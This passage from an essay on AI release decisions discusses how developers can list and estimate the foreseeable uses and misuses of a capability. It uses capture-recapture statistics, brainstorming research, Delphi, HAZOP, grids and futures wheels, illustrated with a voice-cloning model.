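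| Preserving languages | Researchers recorded Passamaquoddy speakers in Maine in 1890 |
| Recording lessons | Language courses on records sold widely |
| Recording telephone calls | Came later, mostly with magnetic tape |

Every use on the list eventually happened in some form, though only about half became established uses of the phonograph itself. That is an impressive count, but the list doesn't show how large each use would be. Music is fourth, after elocution, and the companies that first marketed the improved machine in the late 1880s leased it mainly to offices for dictation. Coin-operated machines that played songs in saloons proved more profitable. Some investors had planned the business around the top of the list and built the wrong product.

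Edison's ten uses include no misuses, such as recording people secretly or selling copies of a performance without paying the performer. Yet in the same article he listed the machine's ability to reproduce a sound without the presence or consent of its source as an advantage, and this ability makes both misuses possible. He was thinking about how the machine could benefit its owner and did not consider how the owner could use it to harm other people.

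Edison's list alone is a poor guide to how well inventors usually predict the uses of their inventions. People still quote it because the phonograph succeeded, and few have kept the lists for machines that nobody bought. Many predictions will also come true if we allow almost 150 years and count uses of other devices, such as tape recorders and telephones.

### Uses that leave no record

These comparisons are possible only for capabilities that were released, since a withheld model leaves no record of use. When OpenAI found no misuse of GPT-2, critics could conclude that its fears had been exaggerated, while supporters could credit its nine months of caution. The smaller versions were public and saw little misuse, which gives the critics some support, but no one can know whether the full model would have been misused if OpenAI had released it in early 2019.

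The record of how people used a model is more misleading when access was restricted. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it expected to look for software flaws, and they did. The observed uses matched the list of imagined uses almost perfectly because Anthropic had decided who got access based on that list.

Even after a full release, lists influence what people do. Companies use launch posts to suggest uses to customers, their sales teams look for buyers who want those uses, and their engineers improve whatever the company has promised. Anthropic promoted coding and built a tool for it, and coding tasks make up around a third of conversations on its chat service. At OpenAI, programming is about 4% of messages on individual accounts. The figures use different units and come from different years, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain all of it. Programmers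 have heard that Claude is good at their work and have chosen to use it. When a benefit that a company listed is realized, it is partly because of the company's efforts rather than its foresight.

Prohibitions make a listed misuse look rarer after release, because they discourage some users and lead others to disguise what they are doing. A list of harms can therefore look alarmist because people acted on it, and a list of benefits can look prescient for the same reason.

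Outsiders have had little chance to compare the lists with real use. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of laboratories hold most of the data on real use, and that what they publish often answers questions they chose themselves. Public collections of conversations exist, but they lean towards casual use. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of how people use Claude, and ran the data collection for them.

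## Estimating how many uses a list has missed

Before a release, there is no record of use to check a list against, but comparing lists that people made separately gives some idea of how many uses are missing. The more the lists overlap, the fewer uses probably remain to be found.

### Two panels and their overlap

Biologists use the same reasoning to count animals, in a method called capture-recapture. They catch some deer, mark them and let them go, then catch another group a few days later. If half of the second group have marks, the biologists probably caught about half of the herd the first time.

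To apply it to a capability, a developer asks two panels to list its uses without consulting each other. Suppose panel A names 24 uses and panel B names 18, and 9 are on both lists. Panel A named half of B's uses, so it probably named about half of all the uses there are, and the estimated total is

24 × 18 / 9 = 48

The panels found 33 different uses between them (24 + 18 − 9), so about 15 are missing.

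El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the missing number directly. Of the uses B named, A named 9 and missed 9. If A did equally well on the uses B overlooked, of which it named 15, it must have missed another 15. El-Emam and Laitenberger also simulated two people checking computer code for mistakes, and got the best results from a version of the formula that corrects for small numbers. Here it gives

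(25 × 19 / 10) − 1 = 46.5

so the correction hardly matters.

The method assumes that both panels search the same set of uses, that every use is equally easy to think of, and that the panels work independently. Someone must also decide which differently worded entries describe the same use.

### Shared training and shared news

Two panels of AI experts will rarely meet the last two assumptions. Their members took similar courses and read the same news, so both panels will name deepfakes. This agreement reflects the news coverage and is not evidence that either panel searched thoroughly.

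Suppose 4 of the 9 shared uses had so much coverage that both panels were certain to name them. Without those, the lists have 20 and 14 uses and share 5. The estimate is then

20 × 14 / 5 + 4 = 60

If 8 of the 9 were famous, it becomes

16 × 10 / 1 + 8 = 168

The same two lists are therefore consistent with 15, 27 or 135 missing uses. The last figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single shared use, but shared knowledge still makes the simple estimate too low by increasing the overlap.

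The estimate would be too high if the panels knew very different things. For example, a panel of bank investigators and a panel of speech therapists would name few of the same uses for voice cloning, and if they had none in common, the formula would divide by zero. Such panels are still a good way to find more uses.

### Estimates from rare mentions

A developer can also make an estimate from a single pool of answers. Suppose it asks a number of people separately and gets 80 mentions, covering 33 different uses. Of these, 14 came up once and 7 came up twice. When many uses have come up only once, there are probably others that by chance haven't come up at all. A formula from the statistician Anne Chao puts the total at

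33 + 14² / (2 × 7) = 47

so about 14 uses are missing.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose there are N uses and each gets λ mentions on average, following the usual distribution for rare, independent events (the Poisson distribution). The expected numbers of uses with no mentions, one mention and two mentions are

N e^(−λ), N λ e^(−λ) and N λ² e^(−λ) / 2

The formula estimates how many uses were never mentioned by squaring the number mentioned once and dividing by double the number mentioned twice. Some uses surely come to mind more easily than others, which tends to make the estimate too low, so 47 is best read as a rough minimum.

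Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a related estimate, which gives the chance that the next mention will be of a new use:

14 / 80 = 17.5%

If the 80 mentions came in random order, the last one would add a new use only if nobody else had named it, which is true of 14 of the 80.

The missing uses make up about 30% of the estimated total (14 of 47) but only 17.5% of expected mentions, because people tend to miss the uses that come to mind least often. Neither figure measures how consequential the missing uses are.

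Both estimates assume that the mentions are independent and come from the same kind of people. If people talk before they write, they will copy each other. Suppose a colleague repeats five of the uses that had come up only once. There are now 9 uses with one mention and 12 with two, the Chao estimate falls to 36, and the chance of a new use falls to 11%. The list looks nearly complete although nobody has thought of anything new. Careless sorting can push the estimate up. If the sorter doesn't notice that "fake ransom calls" and "phoning parents in their child's voice" are the same use, each may count as a rare one.

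### Tests where the truth was known

Nobody seems to have tested these estimates on lists of uses, but software engineers have tested them on lists of defects. In a software inspection, several people read a document separately and note its defects. Researchers can use documents whose defects they already know, then compare the estimate with the true number.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested six estimators on eight documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. The defects were real mistakes that the writers had made, or that engineers had found later in development, and the researchers had put them back. Six to eight software professionals at a NASA centre inspected each document. The researchers then formed every possible team of a given size and applied the estimators to each team's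 results.

Most of the estimates were too low. With two inspectors, the standard capture-recapture formula had a median error of −45%, so a document with 29 defects would typically appear to have about 16. With three inspectors, three of the main estimators had median errors between −28% and −34%. Briand and colleagues concluded that no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, estimators that allow some defects to be harder to find than others worked best. Allowing for differences between inspectors helped less, perhaps because these inspectors were all experienced.

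Chao's estimator was often closer to the truth, but it sometimes gave a figure that was far too high. It can't produce a figure if no defect was found by exactly two inspectors, and it failed in about 13% of cases with fewer than four inspectors.

If two panels typically miss the total by 45%, a developer could divide the estimate of 48 by 0.55 to get 87. Briand and colleagues tried this kind of correction, using the errors on seven documents to adjust the estimates for the eighth. The adjusted estimates were still too low where the originals had been far too low, and too high where the originals had been nearly right.

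Inspectors may be good at estimating what share of the defects they have found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which these estimates had a median error of zero, though a median of zero can hide large errors in both directions. The Oklahoma students did far worse at judging how many solutions to the parking problem they had missed. Inspectors may do better because they learn from defects that turn up later.

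Another approach, from 1972, is to plant mistakes in a program and see what share of them the testers find. A developer could adapt this by collecting 20 uses that people found for a similar model and withholding them from the panel. If the panel named 12 of the 20, it would presumably have named 60% of all uses, so a list of 33 would imply a total of 55. Critics of the original method argued that planted mistakes are easier to find than real ones. Uses that people have already discovered are probably easier to think of too, so 55 would be too low.

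Even a rough estimate can help a developer decide whether to keep looking for uses. In simulations by El-Emam and Laitenberger, the best estimator led to better decisions about whether to inspect again than the usual practice of never reinspecting.

### How much published lists of AI risks overlap

The AI Risk Repository, a public database run from MIT, collects lists of what could go wrong with AI. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the database began in August 2024 with about 770 entries from 43 documents. Version 4, released in December 2025, has 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

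*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts its entries into 7 domains and 24 subdomains, such as "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". The documents it draws on cover an average of only 8 subdomains each, with a range of 1 to 20. Coverage is low partly because some documents have a narrow subject, such as language models.

The documents cover some topics far more often than others. More than 75% discuss the safety and failures of AI systems, 7% discuss risks from several AI systems interacting, and only two documents discuss the welfare of AI systems. Someone who pooled five of the documents at random would have about an 87% chance of missing AI welfare. Such uneven coverage makes capture-recapture estimates too low. The documents also aren't independent, because their authors read each other's work.

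Only one of the seven domains covers malicious use, so the repository is better evidence about lists of harms in general than about lists of misuses. Its categories come from the 74 documents it collects, so it can't show risks that all of them missed. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is.

There doesn't appear to be a catalogue of benefits anywhere near this size. *Responsible AI* (2026) sorts the benefits for businesses into operational ones such as lower costs, strategic ones such as faster innovation, and relational ones such as personalised service. *The Transformation Risk-Benefit Model of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has eight "arenas", including societal, economic and environmental benefits. Both are short outlines, and the business list has no obvious category for using a chatbot to enjoy Shakespeare.

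This gap could leave lists more complete for harms than for benefits, because a developer can check its harms against 74 other lists but has little to check its benefits against. The developer could instead ask the same two panels to list both harms and benefits, then compare how much the panels' answers overlap for each. If the panels appeared to have found 70% of the harms but only 40% of the benefits, the developer would have some reason to suspect that its list is skewed towards withholding the capability, although these percentages treat every use as equally important.

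### How finely to divide uses

The number of uses on a list depends on how broadly each use is defined. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, distinguish a "use case", a whole domain such as hiring and promotion, from a "use", a specific problem such as analysing videos of job interviews. They note that published lists of AI risks range from ten entries to thousands. Even lists on similar subjects can differ a great deal. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) has 9 main categories and 69 smaller ones, while the repository has 7 and 24.

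The choice affects the estimated completeness as well as the total. The middle row of this table repeats the earlier example. The other rows show invented results for the same two panels if someone sorted their answers more coarsely or more finely.

| What counts as one use | Panel A | Panel B | Shared | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broad category, such as fraud | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 100% |
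| A use, such as fake ransom calls | 24 | 18 | 9 | 48 | 69% |
| A use with its target and method | 60 | 50 | 5 | 600 | 18% |

The panels have found everything or almost nothing, depending on the row. The finest row may overstate how much is missing, because most of the 495 missing entries could be small variations on uses the panels had already named. The coarsest row does not count a missing use if it falls within a category the panels had thought of.

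A sensible rule is to list two uses separately if they need different safeguards or would do very different amounts of good or harm. A fake ransom call to a parent and one to a grandparent can share an entry. Fooling a bank's voice-based login needs a separate entry, because the bank can stop it by changing the login. The developer should settle the rule before seeing the overlap, since anyone who wants the list to look complete could merge entries until it does.

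### Whether anyone can count uses at all

All these estimates assume that there is a total number of uses to estimate. The biologist Stuart Kauffman has long argued that there isn't. In *The world is not a theorem*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) ask how many uses a screwdriver has. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty from a window. Tied to a stick, it can spear a fish, and the owner can rent out the spear for a share of the catch.

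Kauffman and Roli argue that the number of uses is indefinite, because new uses appear as the world changes. Nobody could have used a screwdriver to short-circuit an electrical connection in 1265. The uses also have no natural order, and one can't be deduced from another. Someone who uses an engine block as a paperweight can't work out from this that its corners will crack coconuts. Kauffman had already concluded in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) that no procedure could list all the uses of a screwdriver. He and Roli go further, arguing that if we don't know what can happen, we have no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to, and so no way to estimate our error.

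They write mainly about evolution, but they say the argument also applies to technology. If the argument is right, 48 can't be the total number of uses a capability will ever have.

One reply is that a tool's unlimited uses may still fall into a finite number of categories. Most of the screwdriver's uses involve turning, prying, scraping, piercing or propping, and a safety officer who had considered those five would be ready for many uses that nobody had described. The repository gives some support to this reply, since its entries more than doubled between the first version and the fourth while its subdomains went from 23 to 24. This is only modest evidence, because people tend to sort new risks into the categories they already have.

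Kauffman and Roli anticipate a similar objection, that a suitable level of description would capture every possibility. They answer that people can only choose that level based on the world as it is at the time. A list of categories written in 1265 would not have included conducting electricity. This is a good answer to the claim that a set of categories is complete forever. But new categories seem to appear much less often than new details, and people deciding whether to release a capability have to look ahead only a few years.

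In *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, Bugbee drew on Charles Peirce's philosophy of continuity to argue against Kauffman's earlier case for possibilities that nobody can describe in advance.

A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute to use the estimates. Two panels can give a rough idea of how many uses people like them could name now, but not of how many uses a capability will ever have. The estimate from Turing and Good needs even fewer assumptions, because it concerns only the next mention, not the total. Both estimates go out of date when the world changes. Before banks introduced voice-based logins, no panel could have been expected to list fooling those logins as a misuse of voice cloning, so an estimate made then would not have allowed for it.

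## Expert methods for eliciting uses

When an estimate suggests that a list is missing many uses, the developer needs a way to find them. The Oklahoma experiments showed that giving the same people another week adds little. Most formal methods instead change the question or control when people see each other's answers.

This section illustrates the methods with the earlier example of a model built for dubbing films, which clones a voice from a short recording. (In March 2024, OpenAI previewed a similar model that needed 15 seconds of speech.) Suppose the product team, unaided, has listed dubbing, audiobooks, speech for patients who are losing their voices, fraud, and impersonating public figures. The uses the team adds with each method are hypothetical, but the section describes real trials of the methods.

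### Listing alone before meeting

Most teams would start by calling a meeting. Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments that compared the ideas of people talking in a group with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working alone. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of the experiments, even though the researchers counted duplicates only once. The other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference.

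Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. People worked a little less hard when nobody would assess them individually, but most of the loss came from waiting while somebody else spoke. While they wait, people may forget an idea or decide it isn't worth mentioning. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) combined the results of earlier research and found that groups who talked also did worse on quality. The loss was greater in larger groups and when people spoke their ideas aloud instead of writing them down.

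Diehl and Stroebe describe two older experiments that are relevant to expert panels. In one, people listed more uses for an object when they believed that everyone else had a different object. In the other, groups produced the fewest ideas when each member had heard that all the others were experienced. A panel of eminent specialists may therefore be a poor source of unusual uses.

Hearing other people's ideas can also narrow the search. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes an experiment by Kohn and Smith in which people saw typical ideas in a chat window that seemed to come from a partner. Those who saw many of them came up with less novel ideas in fewer categories.

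Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, tested groups whose members worked alone first and then together. These groups produced about three times as many ideas per unit of time as groups that worked together throughout, and their ideas were better on average. Ideas that built on somebody else's were, if anything, slightly worse. Both kinds of group were poor at judging which of their ideas were good, so a team shouldn't discard ideas during the meeting.

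For the voice model, ten people could each read a page on what it does, then spend 20 minutes writing down possible uses before anyone speaks. If everyone starts from the same page, many will write "dubbing" and "fraud". The experiment with objects suggests giving each person a different setting to start from, such as clinics, schools or courts.

### Category names and a warning

The team could also divide the page into sections, such as health, work, family life, money, and law and politics. Under "family life", somebody might add two uses missing from the original list: bedtime stories in the voice of a parent who is away, and harassment by a former partner. Once people run out of ideas, the organiser tells them that lists like theirs usually miss a lot and asks for ten more.

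Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, tested both techniques on students listing their own objectives. They first asked students why they had missed so many of their objectives for choosing a poster. About half of those who gave a usable answer said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough.

Using category names to broaden people's thinking has had mixed results. In one experiment, 158 MBA students listed objectives for choosing a programme. Those given only blank lines listed 9.2 on average, and those given headings such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs" listed 12.7. But when the students went through a master list, both groups recognised an average of 7.9 relevant objectives they had missed. The headings led people to write more specific entries without covering a wider range of objectives.

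A third group saw four sample objectives before starting. After adjusting for the samples, the researchers found that these students did not list significantly more objectives than the unaided group and missed an average of 10.8. A developer who opens the session with "for example, fraud" may therefore do harm.

The next experiment dealt with effort. In it, 295 MBA students first listed an average of 6.4 objectives for a summer internship. Each then got one of six requests to extend the list. Five of the requests included a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at first, and that most can add more.

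| Request | Objectives added (average) | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any under four category names | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning alone made people add five times as many objectives. It probably works because people otherwise think their lists are complete. The students rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones (7.23 out of 9 against 7.28), so they weren't just padding their lists. Adding category names to the warning made no statistically significant difference.

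These averages measure the number of entries, and the experiment with headings shows that a longer list can leave out just as much. A small study of 20 doctoral students is more encouraging. On a second attempt, with category names, they added an average of 2.9 objectives from the master list that they had missed the first time, which increased their coverage by about 30%.

A warning is easy to give and requires no knowledge of the technology, so there is little reason to leave it out. But a developer who has to find nine more uses may invent some that nobody would want.

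### Delphi rounds

Delphi is a way to get a group's opinion without holding a meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed it in the 1950s. The members answer separately, a facilitator shows everyone the anonymous answers, and the members revise their own over two or more rounds.

For the voice model, the developer might recruit 12 experts, including a speech therapist, a dubbing director and a bank's fraud investigator. In the first round, the experts list uses, and the facilitator merges their answers into 40 entries. In the second, they estimate how many people a year would use the model for each entry. Suppose the estimates for patients losing their voices run from 500 to 200,000. The facilitator sends back this range with the experts' reasons, including the therapist's figures on how many patients get the relevant diagnoses. In the third round,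 the range narrows to between 5,000 and 40,000. The developer now has a rough value for n, which most use lists lack.

Delphi can also lose important entries. Perhaps only the fraud investigator knows about a weakness in telephone banking. The other 11 panelists have never seen it and rate it as trivial, so the investigator may defer to them. A facilitator who keeps only widely supported entries would then delete this one. It is safer to keep every entry and record the disagreement.

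*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review of experiments on Delphi, found that Delphi groups did better than groups who met and talked in five of the studies that compared them, worse in one, and equally well in two. Delphi groups also did better than a simple statistical combination of individual answers in 12 studies and worse in two. But Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) asked 227 people to estimate a set of quantities and found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the four methods.

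Most of these trials tested how well people estimate rather than how well they list. In 1974, Andrew Van de Ven ran a trial that was closer to listing, in which groups wrote a job description for counsellors in student dormitories. Delphi groups wrote much richer descriptions than groups that talked. That fits the brainstorming results, because in the first round of Delphi each person lists ideas alone. The later rounds probably help more with estimating how common each use will be than with finding new uses.

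### Guide words from hazard studies

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team divides a plant into parts and states what each part should do. It then applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each statement. For "more flow" in a pipe, the team asks what could cause it and what would happen next.

*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to ethical problems with a robot that helps people at home. It uses seven guide words: more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never. One of the robot's functions was to notice that its user seemed lonely and offer a video call. Under "more", participants thought of seven hazards, including that the user might start to doubt their own feelings because the robot kept telling them they were lonely. They thought they would probably have missed three of the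 seven without the method. But the participants were the five researchers themselves, and nobody tried the task without guide words for comparison.

The voice team can apply the same words to each thing its model does. Menon and colleagues looked only for hazards, but the team can ask about benign uses as well:

| What the model does | Guide word | Benign use | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a voice from a recording | Late: the recording is decades old | Restoring the voice of someone who can no longer speak | Imitating a dead person against the family's wishes |
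| Speaks any text | More: thousands of hours a day | Audiobooks in languages with few readers | Fraud on a larger scale |
| Sounds like a particular person | Opposite: it hides who is speaking | Protecting a witness | Hiding a harasser's identity |
| Checks that the person agreed | Never | Satire of a politician | Impersonation |

Four functions and seven guide words give the team 28 questions. Some make no sense and can be dismissed in a few seconds. The main weakness is that the team considers only the functions it wrote down. A politician who dismisses a genuine recording as a clone isn't using the model, so the team wouldn't find that harm by working through the table.

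*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a similar exercise for people who make decisions about advanced AI systems. They would spend 90 minutes, without automated help, applying guide words such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed" to the system to look for unrecorded objections to its safety case. In another exercise, they would search a plausible analysis for two or three planted errors, without knowing how many there were. This would give the developer some idea of how carefully they read.

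### How many hazards the studies find

Engineers have measured how well hazard studies work, which makes the evidence for them unusually concrete. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to the British Ministry of Defence. Both used HAZOP along with checklists and experience from similar projects. By the end of the assessment, one had listed 40 hazards and the other 41, with 35 in common. The capture-recapture formula from the previous section gives

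40 × 41 / 35 ≈ 47

so each contractor had found 85% to 87.5% of the estimated total. Halfway through, the figures had been between 48% and 67%. Even experienced teams missed simple things, and each contractor listed hazards that the other lacked, such as excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation.

The contractors followed the same safety standard and had similar staff, so their lists weren't fully independent and the final percentages are probably too high. Suokas had earlier checked HAZOP against accident reports and found that it identified 71% of the hazards in them. That is a better test, although accidents reveal only some of the hazards.

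The contractors also disagreed about consequences. They gave the same severity rating to only 23 of the 35 hazards they had both found, and for two of the 35, one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". Differences between their designs explained some of the disagreement. Still, two teams can agree that a use belongs on the list but differ widely about v.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, got much worse results at a London service that monitors patients on blood-thinning drugs. Five staff spent two hours using guide words and "what if" questions, and listed 61 risks. Five others spent six hours examining how each step could fail, and listed 72. Only 17 of the 61 fully matched a risk on the other list, and another 11 partially matched one. Potts and colleagues estimated the total at about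 190 risks, so each group had found roughly a third.

The contractors had each spent about 350 hours on tasks that included finding hazards, and they employed safety specialists. The clinic's staff had never used such methods, and they described risks in more detail, which makes a match less likely. A developer who holds a single afternoon workshop should expect results closer to the clinic's.

Both clinic groups worked from a diagram of the steps that the service controlled. Earlier investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, and the groups largely missed these risks. One group raised the problem of whether patients understood their treatment, but set it aside because it didn't fit the diagram. The voice team would make the same mistake if the functions it analyzed ended when the audio file left its servers.

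Tiredness may matter too. In *Results Matter*, MacGregor compared HAZOP reviews of oil and gas sites with a method that works through each component's possible failures in order. At two sites, the HAZOP teams listed 63% and 56% as many causes of trouble as the other method did. At the first site, they nearly matched the other method on the first part of the plant and exceeded it on the second, but listed 20% as many causes for the last part. MacGregor promotes the rival method, and the decline did not recur at the second site, but a team can easily guard against it by changing the order for a second session. The HAZOP teams also included people who operated and maintained the sites, which helped them find some causes that nobody could have spotted in the drawings.

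An AI system can gain new abilities after its review, which rarely happens with a chemical plant. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts a related method to AI and adds a type of failure in which safeguards don't keep up with retraining, an update or wider use. The voice model's developer should therefore repeat the exercise when it adds a language or starts selling to call centres.

### A grid of users, settings and purposes

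In morphological analysis, a team picks the features that matter, lists several values for each, and considers every combination. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed the method in the 1940s and applied it to types of jet engine.

| User | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Film or game | Entertain |
| Patient | Clinic | Restore speech |
| Teacher | Classroom | Teach |
| Relative | Home | Remember someone |
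| Business | Telephone | Prove identity |
| Criminal | Court | Persuade |

The grid has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. "Relative, home, remember someone" describes a family that wants to hear a grandparent again. "Patient, telephone, prove identity" describes somebody who has lost their voice and wants to pass their bank's voice check. If the team changes "patient" to "criminal", the same act becomes fraud. Because the user has a separate column, the team is less likely to write down an act without asking who would do it.

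Reviewing the combinations at two minutes each would take just over seven hours. A fourth column of six values would raise this to 43 hours. The usual shortcut is to check pairs first. The grid has only 108 pairs, and each one the team rules out, such as a classroom where nobody wants to prove their identity, eliminates six combinations. But a hurried team may rule out the odd pairs that would have led to new uses.

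The grid also covers only what the team writes in its columns. If nobody writes "court", the team loses 36 combinations, including every use that involves evidence. Nobody seems to have measured what share of later uses such a grid would have included. The experiment in which category names produced longer but no more complete lists is a reason to be cautious, since the columns work in much the same way.

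### The futures wheel

The grid helps a team find uses, but not their consequences. Jerome Glenn devised the futures wheel in the early 1970s to map those. The team writes a change in the middle of a page, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in a second ring.

In the middle, the voice team writes "anyone can clone a voice from a short recording". The first ring includes more convincing telephone fraud. In the second ring, banks respond by dropping voice checks. In a third ring, the team might add that this inconveniences customers who can't easily read a screen. The first ring also includes people knowing that cloning is possible, which leads to the politician who dismisses a genuine recording. The team missed this case when it used guide words. Among the benign uses, dubbing films in the actor's own voice could lead to actors licensing their voices,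 and then to work for retired actors.

The wheel grows quickly. With five direct consequences and four more from each entry, the second ring has 20 and the third has 80. The entries also become less likely. If each of three links has a 50% chance, the last consequence has a chance of

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

but it takes up as much of the page as the first. Joe Coates's chain from television to divorce has the same problem. There don't appear to be trials that compare the wheel with a plain list, so the case for it is mainly that it prompts people to look for indirect effects, which the other methods tend to miss.

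### Bringing users and critics into the design

The methods described so far produce a list of uses for someone deciding whether to release a finished product. Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers and officials developed in the 1980s, involves users and critics while the designers can still change the design.

Suppose the voice developer plans to require everyone to read a consent phrase aloud before the model will copy their voice. It invites speech therapists, patients, dubbing actors, an actors' union and bank staff to try a prototype. A therapist points out that some patients can no longer read the phrase aloud, although their families have years of recordings. The safeguard would stop much of the impersonation, but it would exclude the people who would gain most. The developer adds a second route, in which a clinic confirms the patient's wishes. The union objects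 that actors may have to consent to keep their jobs, so the developer lets people withdraw their voice later.

The session produces changes to the product as well as new entries for the list. It could have kept the designers of the solar lighting kit from making the wires a fixed length. But the developer chooses whom to invite, and is unlikely to get a fraudster to attend. Participants may also ask for changes that the developer won't pay for, and a developer that fears leaks may show them too little for the session to be useful.

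The evidence consists mostly of case studies. Dutch researchers used the approach when 16 hospitals introduced a genetic test for breast cancer, and learned about practical obstacles such as getting tissue to the laboratory in usable condition. There was no comparison with similar hospitals that introduced the test in the ordinary way, so it is hard to say how much the approach helped. Outside groups can contribute without having a stake in the product, and public panels recruit people who have none.

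### What assessment offices did with these methods

The US Office of Technology Assessment never settled on a standard method. For each study, its staff set up an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, commissioned papers, held workshops and sent drafts to outside reviewers. The panel didn't have to agree. The staff wrote the report, which set out options for Congress instead of recommending one.

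For the voice model, such a panel would include both a film studio and the actors' union, and the report would describe their disagreement. This avoids the Delphi method's pressure on panelists to move towards a middle view. But a study often took more than a year, and few developers would wait that long.

The European Parliament's foresight unit relies more on prompts, asking its experts to look for effects under seven headings: social, technological, economic, environmental, political, ethical and demographic. In a 2016 study of robots and other networked machines, the unit turned the findings into short scenarios, then examined which European laws might need to change. For voice cloning, the environmental heading would probably produce little, but the demographic heading might remind someone of older customers who bank by telephone, or of languages with few living speakers.

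Neither office seems to have counted how many later effects it predicted in its studies, so their long use of panels and headings is only weak evidence that these methods identify important effects.

### Scoring harms and benefits in the same table

Few institutions give benefits the same treatment as harms. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory do so in their *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, which they wrote for regulators. It has ten categories of harm, such as physical injury, and ten matching categories of benefit, such as physical health. Regulators go through both sets and can score each entry from 1 to 5 on several factors.

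| | Size of the effect | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Scale, scope, duration, disproportionate effect on some groups | Probability, frequency, difficulty of detection, lack of choice |
| Benefits | Scale, scope, duration, proportionate effect across groups | Probability, frequency |

Suppose a regulator considers the voice model as an aid for patients. Under emotional and psychological health, the regulator could score companionship as a benefit, and identity theft, harassment and misattribution as harms. If it gave every factor a 3 and added them up, each harm would get 24 points and each benefit 18, because harms are scored on eight factors and benefits on six.

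The framework's examples for psychological effects are also uneven, with ten harms and four benefits, so a regulator who reads them is reminded of more harms than benefits. The framework suggests a weighted average as one way to combine scores, which keeps the longer list from counting for more because of its length. However, if one harm scores 5 and nine score 1, the average is 1.4, which looks mild. The framework does allow a single severe harm to settle whether a use needs a regulator's attention.

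Some of the scoring instructions mix up different things. For example, a regulator may give physical health benefits a 5 if the system clearly improves health "or sufficient warnings for potential dangers are provided", although warnings reduce harm rather than improve health.

The framework also starts from a use that somebody has already proposed. It would help the voice team find the consequences of speech for patients, but the team would need another method to think of that use in the first place.

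### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to how people use the stories about possible futures that scenarios and futures wheels produce. In *If and Then*, a 2007 essay on nanotechnology, he described arguments that begin by supposing a technology might become possible, then draw out a consequence that seems to need attention now. Along the way, the writer stops treating the "if" as doubtful. Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource and thought people were directing it at imagined futures instead of present problems.

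The voice team could easily reason that if anyone can imitate anyone live, nobody will trust the telephone, and emergency services will then need another way to take calls. A committee that spends an hour discussing this problem may come to treat it as a forecast. In Carroll's study, students thought an election result more likely after imagining it.

Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that keeping speculation out of ethics would be a mistake, since people sometimes need to think about a development before it arrives. Armin Grunwald, the longtime head of the German parliament's technology assessment office, accepted much of the criticism but still thought remote possibilities were worth exploring, as long as nobody mistakes this for advice on a present decision.

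Voice cloning gives Roache some support. Warnings about fraud were speculative when only a few laboratories could imitate a voice well. In 2019 an insurer reported that a British energy company had lost €220,000 to a caller who imitated its parent company's chief executive, apparently with AI. But people remember these warnings because they came true, and nobody keeps a count of the warnings that didn't come true.

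Nordmann's objection is also weaker for most release decisions than for nanotechnology in 2007. The model already exists, so the first "if" is settled and the doubt is about what people will do with the model. Guide words and grids mostly produce uses that are a short step from the model, while each ring of a futures wheel adds another speculative step. The team can still use the wheel and answer much of the objection by writing beside each link its estimate of how likely that link is. The committee would then see that the trouble with emergency calls has, say, a one in eight chance, and could decide how much of its hour to spend on it.

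## Public panels and language models as sources of uses

All the expert methods depend on what the people in the room know. A developer can bring in more knowledge by asking more people, and it will usually gain most from people unlike those it has already asked. The number of uses a new panel adds to a list is

uses the panel names − uses already on the list

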